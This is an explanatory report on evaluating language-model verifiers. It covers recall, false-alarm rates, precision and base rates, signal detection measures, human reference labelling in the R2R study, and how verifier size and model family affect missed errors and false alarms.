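# Language models as verifiers: how model size and prompt bias trade missed divergences against false alarms

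## What a verifier decides and how its errors are counted

A verifier is a language model that reads an item and gives it one of two labels. If the item is a question with a proposed answer, the verifier labels the answer right or wrong. If the item is a pair of passages, the verifier labels them the same or different in meaning, as models of three sizes did in the appendix to *R2R* (Fu et al., 2025). *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan et al., 2025) represents the verifier as a function that takes a problem and a solution and returns 0 or 1. Many papers call a verifier a "judge".

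A verifier can miss a case it is meant to find, or raise a false alarm about an item with nothing wrong in it. How often it makes each error depends on the model, including its size, and on the prompt, whose wording can push doubtful cases towards one label. When a verifier compares two passages, the cases to find are divergences, which are differences that change the meaning, the reasoning or the conclusion. "The drug helped most patients" and "the drug helped some patients" diverge. "Forty people took part" and "there were forty participants" differ only in wording, which is a neutral difference.

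People hand this work to a model mainly because human labels are slow and expensive. *Do LLMs Judge Distantly Supervised Named Entity Labels Well?* (2026) built a dataset of Luxembourgish sentences with names and dates marked in them. Two native speakers each spent six hours on 500 sentences and agreed on 414. At that pace, one person would need about 275 hours for the 22,947 sentences in the dataset's training portion. *DocScope* (2026), a benchmark of questions about long documents, reports that checking answers with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 cost about $4 per thousand. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues report in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (2026) that model labelling at Pinterest cut the time to a label about fifteenfold and the operating cost more than tenfold compared with a human-only workflow. Models are also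 used because, as Lu and colleagues point out, a system in use meets new questions for which nobody has the correct answer to hand.

Evaluating a verifier still requires some labels that people trust. These reference labels usually come from humans, and every measure below compares the verifier's output with them.

### The four outcomes

In an invented example, human readers have sorted 1,000 pairs of passages into 100 that diverge and 900 that differ only in neutral ways. A verifier then flags the pairs it classifies as divergent and passes the rest.

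| | Verifier flags the pair | Verifier passes the pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pair diverges | 80 caught divergences | 20 missed divergences | 100 |
| Difference is neutral | 90 false alarms | 810 correct passes | 900 |
| Total | 170 | 830 | 1,000 |

Textbooks call the four cells true positives, false negatives, false positives and true negatives. Four proportions follow from them:

- Recall (R) is the share of true divergences that the verifier flags: 80 of 100, or 0.80.
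- The false-alarm rate (F) is the share of neutral items that the verifier flags: 90 of 900, or 0.10.
- Precision is the share of flagged items that truly diverge: 80 of 170, or 0.47.
- The base rate (b) is the share of all items that truly diverge: 100 of 1,000, or 0.10.

These measures have different names in different fields. Recall is also called sensitivity, hit rate, detection rate or true positive rate. In medical testing, precision is called positive predictive value and the base rate is called prevalence.

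The false-alarm rate is easy to confuse with the share of flags that are false. In the example, the 90 false alarms are 10% of all neutral pairs but 53% of all flags. Plain accuracy is a poor substitute for either measure, because a program that passed every pair without reading it would label 900 of the 1,000 pairs correctly, while this verifier labels 890 correctly.

### Why precision belongs to the data as well as the verifier

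The link between the four proportions takes two lines to derive. Among N items, bN diverge, and the verifier flags a share R of them, which gives bRN caught divergences. The other (1 − b)N items are neutral, and the verifier flags a share F of those, which gives (1 − b)FN false alarms. Precision is the first count divided by the sum of both, and N cancels:

precision = bR / (bR + (1 − b)F)

With b = 0.10, R = 0.80 and F = 0.10, this gives 0.08 / (0.08 + 0.09), which is the 0.47 in the table. If the same verifier judges 1,000 pairs, half of which diverge, it catches 400 of the 500 divergences and raises 50 false alarms on the 500 neutral pairs, so its precision is 0.89. Precision is higher only because a larger share of the pairs diverge.

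Equivalently, the odds that a flag is sound equal the odds of a divergence in the data, b/(1 − b), multiplied by R/F. In the first set, these odds are 1/9 times 8, or eight sound flags for every nine false ones. At any given base rate, the verifier with the higher R/F therefore has the higher precision, though the precision itself also depends on the base rate.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) shows how the base rate affects the precision of real verifiers. In this benchmark, models judge whether a bibliography entry is "hallucinated", meaning invented or at odds with the record of the real work. Claude Opus 4.7 flagged 90.6% of the hallucinated entries and 15.4% of the valid ones. More than half the entries in the main test split are hallucinated, and at that mix the formula gives a precision of about 87% (a calculation from the published rates). Kim and colleagues put the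 precision at 71.6% for a base rate of 30%. For a base rate of 2%, which they regard as realistic for papers submitted to a conference, they put it at 10.7%, so nearly nine in ten flags would be on valid references.

When positives are rarer still, precision depends mostly on the false-alarm rate. Dobi and colleagues consider a policy that 0.1% of content violates. A false-alarm rate of 0.1% then makes about half of all flags false. By the formula, a fall in recall from 100% to 90% would lower precision only from 50% to 47%.

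All of this assumes that a verifier's R and F stay the same from one dataset to the next. *The predictive receiver operating characteristic curve for the joint assessment*, a paper on medical tests, states that the two rates are constant only if nothing but true status affects the test's outcome. This assumption can fail badly for language models. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 wrongly flagged 41.1% of valid entries on the main split of *HALLMARK*, whose valid papers date almost entirely from 2021 to 2023. It wrongly flagged 75.9% of valid entries from 2024 and 2025, many of them too recent for its training data. The base rate cannot explain the increase, because the false-alarm rate counts only valid entries. The newer valid entries were harder for the model to recognise. A false-alarm rate measured on one kind of neutral item is therefore weak evidence about the rate on another kind, even after correcting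 for the base rate.

### Discrimination and leaning

One verifier may have higher recall than another because it has better discrimination, meaning that it separates divergent pairs from neutral ones more accurately whatever its threshold for flagging. Or it may just flag more readily because of its leaning, the tendency to resolve doubtful pairs one way. Recall alone cannot distinguish these explanations, because a verifier that flags every pair has perfect recall and no discrimination.

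Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception under uncertainty, supplies a measure for each. It assumes that every item yields some amount of evidence for a divergence and that the verifier flags the item when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Neutral items yield varying amounts, which form one bell-shaped distribution; divergent items form another, normally centred higher up. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, describe the two measures in just these terms, d′ ("d-prime") as how far apart the two kinds of item look to the model and c, the criterion, as where it draws the line between them. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas, here with R for recall and F for the false-alarm rate:

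d′ = z(R) − z(F)

c = −½[z(R) + z(F)]

The function z takes a share and gives the point below which that share of the standard normal curve lies. This is the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Half the curve lies below 0, so z(0.50) = 0. Similarly, z(0.80) is about 0.84 and z(0.10) is about −1.28.

The formulas follow from the picture if both distributions are normal and have the same spread. Measured in standard deviations, the neutral distribution is centered at 0, the divergent one at d′, and the threshold is at t. The share of neutral items above t is F, so t = −z(F). The share of divergent items above t is R, so d′ − t = z(R). Adding the two equations gives the formula for d′. The criterion c is the signed distance from the midpoint between the distributions to the threshold, t − d′/2, and substituting for t and d′ gives the second formula. c is positive when the verifier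 tends not to flag items and negative when it flags them readily.

The verifier in the invented example has d′ = 2.12 and c = +0.22. Suppose an added instruction to flag any pair that leaves room for doubt lowers the threshold to c = −0.22 and leaves d′ unchanged. Recall rises to 0.90 and the false-alarm rate to 0.20. On the original 1,000 pairs, the verifier catches ten more divergences but raises ninety more false alarms, so its precision drops from 0.47 to 0.33. The operating point of a model and prompt is their pair of recall and false-alarm rate. Prompt bias is the part of the verifier's leaning toward or away from flagging that comes from the prompt's instructions, criteria and examples.

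Some pairs of models in published results differ in much this way. In *HALLMARK*, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash had a recall of 0.500 and a false-alarm rate of 0.100, while GPT-5.1 had 0.837 and 0.411. Applying the two formulas to these rates, which the paper does not do, gives d′ of about 1.28 for Gemini and 1.21 for GPT-5.1, with c at about +0.64 and −0.38. Despite the gap in recall, the two models separate real from hallucinated references about equally well, but Gemini is biased toward accepting references and GPT-5.1 toward flagging them. Dong and colleagues found that, on a test of whether a model should call a software tool, Google's gemma-2-9b and Microsoft's Phi-3.5-mini had nearly equal balanced accuracy (the average of the shares correct in the two classes), though gemma-2-9b rarely called the tool and Phi-3.5-mini called it on most examples.

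A change in bias alone can also change accuracy. Chen and colleagues had five models audit restaurant recommendations, some correct and some with a planted error, and varied how much detail the recommending assistant appeared to give about its own checking. When the reviews did not name the restaurant they described, pooled accuracy was 0.80 with no account of checking and 0.70 with a detailed one. The false-alarm rate rose from 0.39 to 0.60 and bias (c) moved from −0.94 to −1.59, while sensitivity (d′) went from 2.42 to 2.66. The d′ figures are rough because the models caught 99% to 100% of the errors and z has no finite value at 100%, so the study used a standard correction that moves such rates slightly away from the extreme. The rise in false alarms does not depend on that correction.

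Poor discrimination and bias need different remedies. Cacioli (2026), in *LLMs as Signal Detectors*, argues that a model unable to discriminate needs better training data or a better architecture, whereas one that discriminates well but is too biased needs only recalibration. d′ can also fall below zero. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, points out that bias cannot cause this, since it shifts the threshold for all items alike. A negative d′ means that the model's evidence for divergence is stronger for neutral items than for divergent ones.

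Both measures have limits because the equal-spread assumption is often wrong. Cacioli tested it on three small models' confidence in their own factual answers, and it failed in all 42 combinations of model, dataset and sampling temperature. Equal spreads give a line with a slope of 1 when z(R) is plotted against z(F) as the threshold moves, but the slopes in that study were all lower, some close to 0.5. The departure may be a different size when models judge other texts. If the slope were 0.6, raising the example verifier's false-alarm rate from 0.10 to 0.20 would lift recall only to 0.87, and the calculated d′ would fall from 2.12 to 1.95 even though only the threshold had moved. Small differences in d′ between verifiers with very different leanings therefore deserve little weight.

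The criterion also has a weakness, because its zero point depends on the test items. If the example verifier's threshold stays fixed but subtler divergences replace the original ones, so that recall falls to 0.50, the false-alarm rate stays at 0.10. Yet c rises from +0.22 to +0.64, because the midpoint between the distributions has moved. Dong and colleagues therefore warn against comparing criteria across benchmarks, though the comparison is sound when the items are the same.

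### Which class counts as positive

All of these measures except d′ and accuracy depend on which label counts as "positive", and papers on verifiers define it differently. Lu and colleagues use "positive" for a correct answer, so their false positive is a wrong answer the verifier accepts. Chen and colleagues use it for a rejection, so their false alarm, which is another name for a false positive, is a correct answer the verifier rejects.

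The same verdicts can give very different recall under the two conventions. In the restaurant study, the strictest model was Alibaba's qwen3-next-80b. Under the most elaborate account of checking, again with unlabelled reviews, it rejected 96% of correct recommendations and at least 94% of flawed ones. Its recall is therefore at least 94% if "positive" means that the recommendation is wrong, but only 4% if "positive" means that the recommendation is correct.

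Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025) note in *Balanced Accuracy* that swapping which class counts as positive turns recall into recall for the other class, but turns precision into a different quantity, the share of passed items that were rightly passed. One of their judges, tested on 1,000 items of which 8.3% violated a policy, had a precision of 0.32 with "violating" as the positive class, while its counts give 0.98 with "safe" as the positive class. A swap also reverses the sign of c, so a verifier that leans towards flagging in one paper appears reluctant to flag in another that uses the opposite positive class.

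From here on, the positive class is the divergence, or the wrong answer when the items are answers. Under this convention, a strict verifier has high recall, a high false-alarm rate and a negative c. Figures that follow the opposite convention need converting before they can be compared. For example, the false positive rate of Lu and colleagues becomes the share of errors missed, 1 − R, and their true positive rate becomes 1 − F.

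## Defining a divergence and labelling a reference set by hand

Counting missed divergences requires a definition of divergence and a set of pairs labelled by that definition. Fu, Ge and colleagues (2025), in *R2R*, needed such labels to train a system in which a small language model writes most of an answer. A large model takes over only at tokens (words or parts of words) where the small model's choice would change the course of the reasoning, so the training data had to identify those tokens.

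### How R2R labels a difference

The labelling runs in four steps:

1. A model with 32 billion parameters, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, writes a full response to a question.
2. A 1.5-billion-parameter model from the same series predicts the next token at every position, each time given the large model's text up to that point. The two models choose the same token about 89% of the time, and the pipeline drops those positions.
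3. At the other 11%, the small model's token replaces the large model's, and the large model continues from there to the end of the sentence.
4. A verifier, Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B, compares the new sentence with the original and labels the difference neutral or divergent.

The paper illustrates this with the question of what 9999² − 9998×1000 equals. The large model begins with "Let's think step by step", where the small model would have written "Let us". When the large model continues from "Let us", it writes "think about it step by step", so the difference is neutral. The large model then writes that 9999² "is hard, rewrite it", where the small model would have written digits instead of "hard". When the large model continues from those digits, the sentence becomes "9999² is 999801". This difference is divergent because one sentence postpones the calculation and the other gives a value, which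 happens to be wrong. The large model finishes the sentence in both versions, so any change in meaning comes from the one swapped token.

In the training set of 7.6 million tokens, about 815,000 differed, and the verifier labelled 373,000 of those divergent. That is 4.9% of all tokens, but the verifier checks only the tokens that differ, so the base rate of divergence for it is 46%. The paper codes neutral as 1 in its equations but as 0 in its algorithm listing.

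### Four annotators and two versions of the truth

All of those labels came from a model, so Fu and colleagues also ran a human study. Four undergraduates labelled 1,357 differences from the first six questions of the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), using the same context and instructions as the model verifiers. Three students' labels were used to set the reference labels, and the fourth student's labels served as a human baseline.

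The three annotators did not always agree, so the study scored the fourth against two sets of reference labels. When a difference counted as divergent if most of the three said so, 24.8% of the differences were divergent, and the fourth annotator had a recall of 0.84 and a precision of 0.59. When all three had to agree, the share fell to 11.9%, recall rose to 0.96 and precision dropped to 0.32.

The fourth annotator's labels are identical in both cases. Approximate counts, calculated from the published rates, show where the change comes from:

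| Votes for "divergent" among the three | Pairs | Flagged by the fourth annotator |
|---|---|---|
| Three | 162 | 155 (96%) |
| Two | 175 | 128 (73%) |
| One or none | 1,020 | 197 (19%) |
| Total | 1,357 | 480 (35%) |

Majority truth counts the top two rows as divergent, and unanimous truth counts only the first. Recall is higher under unanimous truth because it excludes the 175 two-vote pairs, which the fourth annotator was more likely to miss. But the 128 flags on those pairs become false alarms. Correct flags fall from 283 to 155 out of the same 480, so precision roughly halves.

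By the formulas given earlier, discrimination (d′) also rises from about 1.9 to 2.3, and leaning (c) falls from −0.06 to −0.58. The same person, who looks evenly balanced under one rule, looks better at discriminating and much readier to flag under the other.

A left-out human's score is best read as a baseline for one rule and one set of pairs. People often treat it as the ceiling for a verifier, which is hard to defend, at least without naming the rule. By these figures, a verifier with a precision of 0.45 would fall well short of the fourth annotator under majority truth but comfortably beat the same annotator under unanimity. Unanimity also builds low precision into the test. Any of the three students who set the truth would have perfect recall by definition, but one who flagged a quarter of the pairs would have a precision of only 0.48. The human score isn't a true upper limit under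 majority truth either, because a vote of three cancels some individual slips, and a model could agree with that vote more closely than a fourth person does.

### Wording the criterion

Fu and colleagues apply the definition of a divergence to the current sentence alone. A simpler criterion would be whether the final answer changes, and the two can give very different base rates.

Khan and Kumar (2026), in *Vega-Fafnir*, studied speculative decoding, which speeds up a model by guessing several tokens ahead and having the model check the guesses in one pass. In exact arithmetic, guessing doesn't change the text. On a real processor, slight rounding differences can flip the choice between two nearly tied tokens. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, checking four guesses at a time changed 90 of 150 outputs.

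Khan and Kumar took pairs of outputs that differed in their text on multiple-choice science questions and compared the option letters. The letter changed in only 2 of 192 pairs (1.0%, with a 95% interval of 0.3% to 3.7%). Both changes came from padding the prompt to a fixed length, and none of the 52 pairs from speculative decoding itself changed letter. The 192 pairs pool four ways of running the model on overlapping questions, so they provide less information than 192 separate questions would.

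This 1% is weak evidence of how often a small model's token would change a large model's answer. Rounding flips a token only when the model gives two tokens almost equal probability, whereas a 1.5B model may favour a token that the 32B model would rate as unlikely. The study does show how much text can change without changing the answer. But nobody labelled the 192 pairs for changes of meaning, and an explanation can change a good deal while the answer letter stays the same. Labelling by comparing letters is therefore enough for someone who only needs a benchmark score to hold steady, but not for someone who audits the reasoning.

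Fu and colleagues considered judging each difference by the finished response, but rejected this for training because full continuations took too much compute and a router could hardly learn an effect that appears thousands of tokens later. On 17 AIME questions that the 32B model solved, correcting only the divergences marked by their sentence-level labels kept 16 answers right, with the large model supplying 3% of the tokens. This supports the labels as a set, but doesn't show that each divergence, left uncorrected, would have led to a wrong answer.

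Some criteria are also easier to apply consistently than others. In *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026), two annotators judged whether an answer matched a known correct one and agreed on all 200 overlapping items, though the paper calls this atypical for a task with ambiguous cases. The *R2R* students, who judged meaning, were unanimous on only about half of the differences that a majority called divergent. Better wording may prevent some of this disagreement. When two annotators for *PremiseCheck* (2026), a system that fact-checks peer reviews, sorted 178 faulty review comments, they disagreed on 38, and in 17 of those one chose "factual" and the other "judgment". If a pilot round reveals this kind of confusion between labels, researchers can clarify the instructions before the main labelling starts.

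### Choosing the unit of comparison

A pair of single tokens has no meaning to compare, so the pipeline extends each to the end of its sentence. With a longer unit, more differences may turn out to be harmless. For example, if one version states a step a sentence later than the other, comparing single sentences may flag a divergence even though the paragraphs mean the same thing.

Fu and colleagues tested this on some AIME questions by extending the comparison from one sentence to five. The share of tokens labelled divergent fell from 2.91% to 2.66%, a net drop of about one in twelve. They kept the single sentence because it takes less compute. More labels may have changed than the net drop shows, since a longer continuation can also reveal a divergence that looked neutral after one sentence.

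When a model samples its tokens at random from its predicted probabilities, two continuations of the same text may diverge by chance. Fu and colleagues propose sampling several pairs of continuations and counting a token as divergent only if its pairs diverge at least as often as the large model diverges from itself, though they used only one sample per token for their training data. An auditor comparing sampled outputs can at least label some pairs from a single model to estimate how often outputs diverge by chance.

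### Choosing annotators and settling disagreements

A single left-out annotator gives a weak baseline. In *VIGOR* (2026), a benchmark on whether models' visual explanations are correct, three reviewers rated the same annotations. Depending on whose ratings served as the reference, precision was 0.80, 0.83 or 0.91 and recall was 0.83, 0.79 or 0.87. Differences of that size between people could easily hide a difference between two verifiers. With four annotators, leaving out each one in turn gives four baselines from the same labels.

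Adding annotators also changes which pairs each rule labels divergent. Suppose each annotator independently flags a true divergence 90% of the time and a neutral difference 20% of the time. A majority of three finds 97% of the divergences and wrongly includes 10% of the neutral pairs. Unanimity among three finds only 73% but includes under 1%, and with five annotators it finds 59%. Unanimity gives a clean set of divergences, useful for measuring recall on clear cases, but leaves real divergences among the neutral pairs. A sensible approach is to measure recall on pairs that all annotators call divergent and the false-alarm rate on pairs that all call neutral, and to report results for contested pairs separately.

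Adjudication is the alternative to counting votes. For *xVerify* (2025), a model that checks answers, six annotators did most of the labelling, and two senior annotators handled the complex cases and the discrepancies. *VeriTrail* (2025), on detecting claims that their source material does not support, used four annotators who had passed a test. The majority label stood for 81% of claims. For the rest, an author chose the label because there was no majority, the claim needed evidence the annotators had not received, or the annotators had misapplied the instructions or missed something.

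Adjudication can correct plain mistakes, whereas a vote can only outnumber them. But it also makes the reference depend on one person's judgement. *VeriTrail* found that some disagreements were errors while others were reasonable readings of the same text. If an adjudicator overrules a reasonable reading, the label makes an ambiguous pair look certain. The adjudicator should work without seeing the verifier's output, or the reference will drift towards it.

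### Handling undecidable pairs

Some pairs stay doubtful even after everyone has read the instructions properly. *Verifying the Verifiers* (2025), a study of models that check facts against documents, had two annotators judge whether a model's reasoning was correct and whether any point in it was debatable. When neither found anything debatable, the dataset's original label counted as wrong if both judged the reasoning correct, and the model counted as wrong if both judged it incorrect. The remaining items counted as ambiguous, provided neither annotator had made a mistake. An extra round of checking for such mistakes revised 65 annotations out of 106 cases, so a second reading is worthwhile before anyone sets a pair aside.

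People disagree about when to use a third label. In *PremiseCheck*, 21 of the 38 disagreements involved the label "unclear". *VIGOR* avoided a third class by counting "neutral" ratings as disagreement, which is simple but puts every doubtful item in that class.

Leaving out doubtful pairs makes an annotator or verifier look more accurate. If the 175 two-vote pairs in the *R2R* study are excluded, the fourth annotator gets the better figure from each set of labels: the recall of 0.96 from the unanimous labels and the false-alarm rate of 0.19 from the majority labels. It is safer to keep such pairs, score the verifier once with all of them labelled divergent and once with all of them labelled neutral, and publish both results.

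### How many divergences the set needs

With n true divergences, each either caught or missed, the standard error of the measured recall is

√(R(1 − R)/n)

For the fourth annotator under majority truth, R is 0.84 and n about 337, which gives 0.020. A 95% interval reaches about two standard errors either way, so recall lies between roughly 0.80 and 0.88. Turning the formula round gives the number of divergences for a chosen error, n = R(1 − R)/error². Dividing by the base rate then gives the number of pairs to label. For an expected recall of 0.80, the calculation comes out as follows:

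| Standard error of recall | True divergences needed | Pairs to label at a base rate of 24.8% | At 11.9% | At 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 64 | 260 | 540 | 6,400 |
| 0.02 | 400 | 1,600 | 3,400 | 40,000 |
| 0.01 | 1,600 | 6,500 | 13,400 | 160,000 |

The criterion and the voting rule therefore affect how many pairs a team must label. If a team switches from counting changed meanings to counting changed answers, the base rate might fall from 25% to 1%, and the team would then need about 25 times as many pairs to estimate recall with the same certainty.

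The formula assumes that the pairs are independent, but the 1,357 differences come from only six questions, so a verifier that misreads one question may go wrong on dozens of pairs. With about 56 divergences per question, even a correlation of 0.02 between pairs from the same question would raise the standard error from 0.020 to about 0.029. Labelling fewer pairs per question, from more questions, would give more certainty for the same work. The formula also fails at the extremes, where 30 catches out of 30 give a standard error of zero. Khan and Kumar use Wilson intervals, which avoid this. For 30 out of 30, the Wilson interval extends down to a recall of 0.89.

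### When models supply the reference labels

Most teams can't collect tens of thousands of human labels, but letting a model do part of the work can leave its errors undetected. In *Inferential Question Answering* (2026), people reviewed the answers that a model-based grader had marked correct. Such a review can remove answers the grader wrongly accepted, but it can't recover correct answers the grader rejected, because nobody looks at those. Similarly, if people built a divergence set by checking only what a verifier flagged, that verifier would have perfect recall on the set regardless of how many divergences it had missed.

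Treating the agreement of several models as the truth is also circular, though less obviously. A verifier's score then measures how closely it resembles the panel, and any error the whole panel shares becomes part of the reference. Khan and Kumar have a small numerical parallel. They compared five ways of running the same model with a fixed reference run and found 71 positions where at least one of the five chose a different token from the reference. At 18 of those, all five agreed with each other, so checking for disagreement among them would have missed a quarter of the cases. Different models should share fewer errors than five runs of one model, but models with similar training data will share some. In *R2R*, the two models that produce the sentences and the 72B verifier all have Qwen in their lineage. Fu and colleagues compute their trained router's recall against the verifier's labels,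 so it does not measure the verifier's own errors.

A verifier's consistency also can't replace a human check. For *VERITYGATE* (2026), a rule-based check on whether generated text is faithful to structured data, three people rated a small set of claims. The majority rating matched the verifier's on 12 of 24 items, with a kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.02. The paper takes this as support for mechanical verification, because the raters also disagreed among themselves while the verifier gave the same result on every run. That inference does not hold, because a program that approved every claim would be just as repeatable. All three raters disagreed with the verifier on five items, and those at least need an explanation other than noise in the human ratings.

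A human audit of model-made labels is a workable compromise if the people label blind. *Are We on the Right Way for Assessing Document Retrieval-Augmented Generation?* (2025) reports 97% agreement between model and human judgements on a sample of 200 queries, and 92% on labels for which pages held the evidence. Annotators then resolved the remaining discrepancies. When positives are rare, agreement rates have the same weakness as plain accuracy. *PremiseCheck* went further by recomputing its results with human labels. GPT-5.5 had labelled the 178 comments originally, and two of the paper's authors relabelled them in different random orders without seeing the model's labels. On the 47 errors that both people called factual, the system's lead over GPT-5.5 working alone was 2.7 points, with an interval from −6.9 to +11.6. With only 47 positives, the human labels neither overturned the result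 nor confirmed it.

Labels can also be true by construction. In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) generated variants of answers that keep the mathematical meaning, so any rejection is an error and no human has to judge it. The audit covered 307,420 verdicts from four verifiers. Such variants are neutral differences in this report's terms, and they can be used to measure the false-alarm rate. Planting known errors in correct texts gives the divergences needed to measure recall. Both methods take little work and avoid circularity, but planted errors may be easier to spot than the ones models make by themselves, so a hand-labelled sample of natural pairs is still needed to check whether the rates hold there too.

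## Choosing the size of the verifier

Fu and colleagues used the students' labels to compare verifiers of different sizes on the same 1,357 pairs. They gave the same instructions to three of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, with 72 billion, 7 billion and 3 billion parameters (72B, 7B and 3B). Parameters are the numbers a model learns in training, and a model with more of them needs more computing to run.

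The study reports recall and precision. Rearranging the precision formula gives the false-alarm rate, with P for precision:

F = bR(1 − P) / (P(1 − b))

For the 72B model under majority truth, this is 0.248 × 0.88 × 0.38 / (0.62 × 0.752), or 0.18. The last three columns below use this calculation and the earlier formulas for d′ and c.

| Reference labels | Verifier | Recall | Precision | False-alarm rate | d′ | c |
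|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority | 72B | 0.88 | 0.62 | 0.18 | 2.10 | −0.13 |
| Majority | 7B | 0.85 | 0.54 | 0.24 | 1.75 | −0.16 |
| Majority | 3B | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.23 | 1.24 | +0.13 |
| Majority | Fourth annotator | 0.84 | 0.59 | 0.19 | 1.86 | −0.06 |
| Unanimous | 72B | 0.97 | 0.33 | 0.27 | 2.51 | −0.63 |
| Unanimous | 7B | 0.94 | 0.28 | 0.33 | 2.00 | −0.55 |
| Unanimous | 3B | 0.75 | 0.26 | 0.29 | 1.23 | −0.06 |
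| Unanimous | Fourth annotator | 0.96 | 0.32 | 0.28 | 2.35 | −0.58 |

Under majority truth, shrinking the verifier from 72B to 7B mainly lowers precision. The 7B model misses about 10 more of the 337 divergences but raises about 60 more false alarms. Shrinking it further to 3B mainly lowers recall, since the 3B model misses about 54 more divergences than the 7B model and raises slightly fewer false alarms.

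Poorer discrimination explains only part of that second drop. With the 7B model's criterion, the 3B model's d′ of 1.24 would have given a recall of 0.78 and a false-alarm rate of 0.32. But its criterion also moved towards "neutral", which lowered recall to 0.69 and kept the false-alarm rate at 0.23. Someone who checked only false alarms would therefore rate the 3B model as highly as the 7B. A prompt that pushed the 3B model towards flagging might recover some recall, but it would also raise more false alarms.

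The models rank the same way under unanimous truth, but the 3B model falls further behind. Of the 162 pairs that all three students called divergent, the 72B model missed about 5, the 7B model about 10 and the 3B model about 40. The 3B model therefore also misses divergences that people agree on. The fourth annotator's discrimination falls between that of the 72B and 7B models under both rules.

Most of this doesn't show up in the accuracy scores. Against the majority labels, the 72B model scored 0.84, the 7B 0.78 and the 3B 0.75, but a program that called every pair neutral would also score 0.75. Against the unanimous labels, that program would score 0.88, compared with 0.76 for the 72B model.

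### Which gaps exceed sampling error

If the pairs were independent, the standard error of the gap between two recalls would be

√(R₁(1 − R₁)/n + R₂(1 − R₂)/n)

with n = 337. The same formula works for false-alarm rates, with n = 1,020 neutral pairs.

| Comparison | Gap in recall | Standard error | Gap in false-alarm rate | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 72B and 7B | 0.03 | 0.026 | 0.06 | 0.018 |
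| 7B and 3B | 0.16 | 0.032 | 0.01 | 0.019 |

The 72B model raises fewer false alarms than the 7B model, and the 3B model has lower recall than the 7B. Both differences exceed two standard errors, the usual threshold, but the other two could easily be due to chance. The 72B model's recall is 0.04 higher than the fourth annotator's, a difference that is also within sampling error.

The pairs aren't independent, though, because they come from six questions. If the correlation within questions is again 0.02, the standard errors for recall grow by a factor of about 1.45. The standard errors for the false-alarm rate roughly double, because each question has about 170 neutral pairs. The 3B model's loss of recall is still about 3.5 standard errors, but the 72B model's advantage in false alarms shrinks to 1.6. With six questions, the threshold for significance is also closer to 2.6 standard errors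 than to 2.

This correction is probably too harsh. All three models labelled the same pairs, so a question that confuses every model raises all their error rates and partly cancels out when the models are compared. Results for each question would help. If the 7B model had a higher false-alarm rate than the 72B model on all six questions, that would be fairly strong evidence that it is worse, because a result that consistent would occur only once in 32 times if the two were equally good. For now, there is good evidence that the 3B model is weak. The 72B model is probably better than the 7B, but its advantage could be specific to these questions.

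A team that runs its own comparison should record which pairs each verifier gets right, because this allows a paired test, which needs far fewer labels. Separating recalls of 0.88 and 0.85 by two standard errors takes about 1,040 divergences per verifier if the samples are independent, but about 400 in total if both verifiers label the same pairs and disagree on 9% of the divergences. The students' set has 337 divergences, so at that rate of disagreement the gap would fall just short of two standard errors even with a paired test.

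### Size, false alarms and missed errors

Lu and colleagues studied the same question more broadly, testing 37 models from seven families on nine benchmarks that covered mathematics, logic puzzles, common sense and factual knowledge. Their analysis of size used the 21 post-trained models, which ranged from 0.5B to 72B parameters. Each verifier wrote out its reasoning before giving its label.

Within families, larger verifiers were consistently more accurate and raised fewer false alarms, meaning they rejected fewer correct answers. The share of wrong answers they accepted changed much less consistently with size and often rose, so a larger verifier could miss more errors than a smaller one from the same family. In the students' pairs, the clearest improvement from 7B to 72B was also in false alarms. Neither result supports the common expectation that the main benefit of a larger verifier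 is catching more errors.

Fewer false alarms and more missed errors could simply mean that larger models lean towards accepting answers. Lu and colleagues use another measure, verifier gain, that helps rule this out. It is the share of accepted answers that are correct, minus the share of all answers that are correct. If a is the share of all answers that are correct,

gain = a(1 − F) / (a(1 − F) + (1 − a)(1 − R)) − a

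The gain depends on the ratio (1 − F)/(1 − R), which is how much more often the verifier accepts correct answers than wrong ones. Under the equal-spread model, if a verifier only becomes readier to accept, its acceptance rate rises by a larger factor for wrong answers than for correct ones, so the ratio and the gain fall. Lu and colleagues found that stronger models produced larger gains when they checked answers from other model families, so those models must have been better at telling correct answers from wrong ones.

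When models checked their own answers or answers from their own family, stronger models accepted more of the wrong ones. The study traced this to similarity between the solver's and the verifier's solutions. It converted the solutions of 12 models into numerical representations of their content and compared them for each pair of solver and verifier. The more similar the solutions were, the more wrong answers the verifier accepted, both within and across families. A verifier's family therefore matters as well as its size, and replacing a small verifier with a larger model from the solver's family may increase the number of missed errors.

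The effect may be weaker for pairs of passages. In *R2R*, the same large model writes nearly all of both sentences, and the verifier has to compare them rather than decide whether either is right. A verifier that shares the large model's misconception can miss a wrong answer but still detect that two sentences differ. Nobody has tested this on the students' pairs, where all three verifiers came from one model family.

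### Easy problems, hard problems and strong generators

The benefit of a larger verifier also depends on what it checks. *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 open models of 2B to 72B parameters and OpenAI's GPT-4o, each as both a generator of answers and a verifier. The 12 benchmarks contained 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions and 901 reasoning problems in ordinary language. Every model answered every problem 64 times. The paper measured a problem's difficulty by the average success rate across all 15 models, and a model's ability by its own success rate. The verifiers then judged eight answers from each model to each problem, four right and four wrong where possible.

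Problem difficulty mainly affected false alarms. Verifiers accepted more of the correct answers as problems became easier, but the share of wrong answers they caught followed no clear trend. Case studies suggested that a verifier often solves the problem itself and compares answers, so it rejects a correct answer when its own solution is wrong. Zhou and colleagues tested this by having another model read GPT-4o's written reasoning. In 39.1% of GPT-4o's false alarms on the hard problems, its own solution contained a mistake.

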